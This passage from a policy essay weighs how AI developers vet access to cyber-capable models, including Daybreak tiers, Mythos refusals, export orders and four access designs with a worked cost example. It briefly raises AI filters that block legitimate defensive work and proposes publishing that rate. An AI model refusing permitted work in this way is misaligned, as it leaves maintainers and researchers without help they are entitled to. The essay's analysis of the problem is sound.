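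OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals can apply only for Blue and need a physical security key to log in. Blue does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, so a lone researcher cannot apply for fuller use of it, as they can with Anthropic's strongest public model.

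Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules provide for an appeal to an outside body. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed general grounds for refusal, such as an identity it cannot confirm, a government that could force the applicant to hand over access, or customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic does not promise to say which ground applied. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

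Some secrecy is reasonable, because a fraudster who learns which check he failed also learns what to fix. But telling applicants whether the problem was identity, purpose or security would reveal little, and companies make mistakes. OpenAI removed some people's Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

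### Who is left out

Small software maintainers are much more likely to get access than they were in April, but they may not be able to afford to use it much. On Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Mythos models require extra usage credits. In The Wire, the Indian entrepreneur Pravin Kaushal argues that access and price hold back a start-up in Bengaluru more than the cost of following regulations. To help, Anthropic has offered a free scanner for open-source projects and a $35 million fund, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But when it launched the scanner, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

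Kaushal also wants India's AI Safety Institute to make developers publish how often their filters block legitimate work. This would be useful outside India too, because that rate determines how many people need special access. A maintainer checking her own code would have little reason to apply for it if the ordinary model rarely blocked her.

Independent researchers can get defensive access but normally cannot use either company's programme to write exploits, which keeps them from repeating tests like Anthropic's Firefox experiment. They also have no institution to negotiate for them when they lose access. More than 100 security researchers objected that the June export order was hindering legitimate defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

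Worker and consumer groups have a different complaint. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) pointed out that the organisations Anthropic first brought together included no labour union, civil-society group or AI accountability organisation. Scorah and Petras run an alliance of such organisations, so they have an interest in getting them a bigger role. Most unions have no important code to scan, so giving them the model would add risk for little benefit. They have a much stronger case for helping to write the rules, which affect whose safety comes first. A nurses' union, for example, could argue that hospital software should take priority over banking software.

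### Countries without a partner

In April, foxphilip argued in *5 Takes on Mythos* that "middle powers", countries with some influence but no leading AI developer of their own, were losing access to strategically important abilities. At the time, no company or government in Europe was known to be a member of Glasswing. He wrote that delayed access to a video generator does little harm, but delays in getting a tool for securing banks and power stations affect national security. Few of these countries can build such models themselves, so he wanted them to use whatever leverage they had to bargain for access.

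The June expansion partly addressed this. But ten days later the US export order cut off every foreign user, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". A country that plans its defences around a hosted model depends on both the company and the company's government.

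The gap closed sooner than foxphilip expected, though. He thought open-weight models would probably need one to two years to catch up with Mythos Preview, but Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks after about seven months. No foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. Middle powers lost months of preparation this time, which is serious but not as bad as permanent exclusion. They could lose more if the next gap is longer or if Chinese developers stop publishing their best weights.

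With wider access, a company also has to decide which governments to treat as safe allies. Suppose a country's cybersecurity agency asks for Mythos to protect hospitals. The agency reports to the same minister as a police unit that spies on journalists, and an election next year may bring in a government that ignores the courts. If Anthropic refuses, the hospitals stay exposed, but if it agrees, the police unit may end up using the model to break into journalists' phones.

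Anthropic's October grounds for refusal include sensible concerns about diversion and forced access, but they are not enough to decide such a case. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using the latest Mythos model in June. That agency spies as well as defends, so a rule against spy agencies would exclude it too. Trusting American courts more than those of some other countries is a political judgement. Anthropic may have good reasons for it, but a company that also sells to governments is badly placed to make that judgement.

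It would be easier to decide who should get access for a specific purpose. The hospital team could be allowed to test named systems, with separate accounts and logs that an outsider reviews, while the police unit could be refused access. Some governments would still be too dangerous to give access on any terms. A public list of these governments, made under law and open to challenge, would be better than a company's private opinion. The list would still be political, and one drawn up in Washington would not reassure the European lawmakers.

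### Four ways to choose users

Anthropic and OpenAI already run their own lists. The other three designs in the table would move some or all of the decision elsewhere.

| Design | Who decides | What users can do | How misuse is caught | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run list | The developer | Whatever their tier allows, on the developer's computers | The developer's filters and logs | Reapply |
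| Published criteria with appeal | The developer, under rules a public body approves | The same | The same, with logs open to the reviewer in a dispute | Get a reason, then an independent review by a deadline |
| Tiers run by a regulator | A regulator or public evaluation body | More as the tier rises | Identity checks, logs and revocation under public rules | Complain or go to court, where the law allows |
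| Public facility | A public panel | Approved projects, without holding the weights | Staff check the project and whatever leaves the facility | Revise the project or appeal to the panel |

A volunteer might maintain a small file-decompression library that thousands of products include. She works on it in the evenings, without an employer's backing or a security qualification.

Her prospects under a developer-run list have changed a lot this year. In April she could have applied through Anthropic's programme for open-source maintainers, but even Stenberg, whose curl is far better known than her library, waited weeks and never got direct access. She can now apply for Defense Access, which would let her use Mythos to find and confirm flaws in her library, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That speed is the best argument for leaving the choice with the developer. But if Anthropic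 turns her down, she may never learn why.

Under published criteria, she would send the same documents and the company would run the same checks. But if the company could not confirm that she maintained the library, it would have to tell her so, and she could prove that she did by posting a code from the project's account. If the company still refused, an independent reviewer would decide within, say, ten days. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the checks that banks run on customers. The comparison suggests how to divide the work, since banks do the checking but the law determines much of what they must check.

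Toh and Jain offer the most developed proposal here for tiers run by a regulator. A public body would classify each AI system by its ability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system would go into the highest tier that any of these indicated. Simple learning tools would be open to anonymous users, while research systems would require registration. Mythos would almost certainly be in the top tier, which is for "vetted organizations and purposes".

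The volunteer has a good purpose but belongs to no organisation. A regulator could solve this by letting an established software foundation vouch for her, but somebody would have to write that rule. She might also need approval in two countries, her own and the developer's. In the closest real precedent, the first users the government approved, in June, were what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). An official choosing such a group quickly is unlikely to think of her.

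A public facility would let her bring her code to the model. National statistics offices already work similarly, letting approved researchers analyse confidential records in a secure setting but not copy them. She would leave with a list of flaws and some repairs, and staff would check that she was not also taking exploits for other people's software. This would work well for a yearly inspection, or for the independent researchers who cannot write exploits under the current programmes. It would suit her everyday work less well, because she needs to check the library each time she changes it.

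The facility's designers would also have to decide where to keep the weights. If the facility had its own copy, it could keep working after the developer withdrew access, but thieves would have one more place to steal the weights from. If it connected to the developer's computers instead, there would be no extra copy to steal, but a company or government could cut off its access.

### What each added user costs

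Every user a developer admits is another possible source of leaks or misuse, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview showed. Stricter vetting reduces this risk, but while honest applicants wait for access, the flaws in their software stay unfixed.

An invented example shows how to weigh delays for honest applicants against attackers kept out. Suppose 10,000 people apply for defensive access and 20 are attackers. A two-day check admits five attackers, while a six-week check admits one. The slow check stops four more attackers but makes 9,980 honest applicants each wait 40 more days, which is about 100,000 days of lost access per additional attacker stopped. Now suppose only 200 people apply for the most dangerous tier, and 20 are attackers. With the same checks, the loss is 1,800 days per additional attacker stopped, and each of those attackers could have done more damage.

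Checks should be fast for defensive access and slow for the most dangerous tier, which is roughly how Anthropic's programme works now. If the criteria were published and applicants could appeal, most would still get a quick answer from the company, which has the logs and can cut off a user it catches. Only disputed cases would take longer, and the reviewer would need to see the applicant's file but wouldn't need access to the model. A regulator that vetted everyone would probably be slower and no better at spotting misuse. Of the four designs, published criteria with an appeal are therefore the best for ordinary defenders, with a public facility for independent researchers whose work needs exploits.

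The public body must approve the criteria, because a developer that wrote them alone could exclude its competitors and cite safety as the reason. The government's part in reviewing top-tier applicants also needs published criteria. After the June order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that companies would have to "perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut".

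There is little evidence for preferring this design. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not show how many people apply, how many the companies refuse, or how many approved users they later remove for misuse. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the current checks are too loose or too strict. Anthropic could send a random sample of its refusals to outside reviewers and publish how often they disagree, which would indicate how often an appeal would change the decision. Appeals would rarely matter if the reviewers would have admitted only 2% of those applicants. A figure of 30% would mean that the company is turning away many of the people it says it wants to help.
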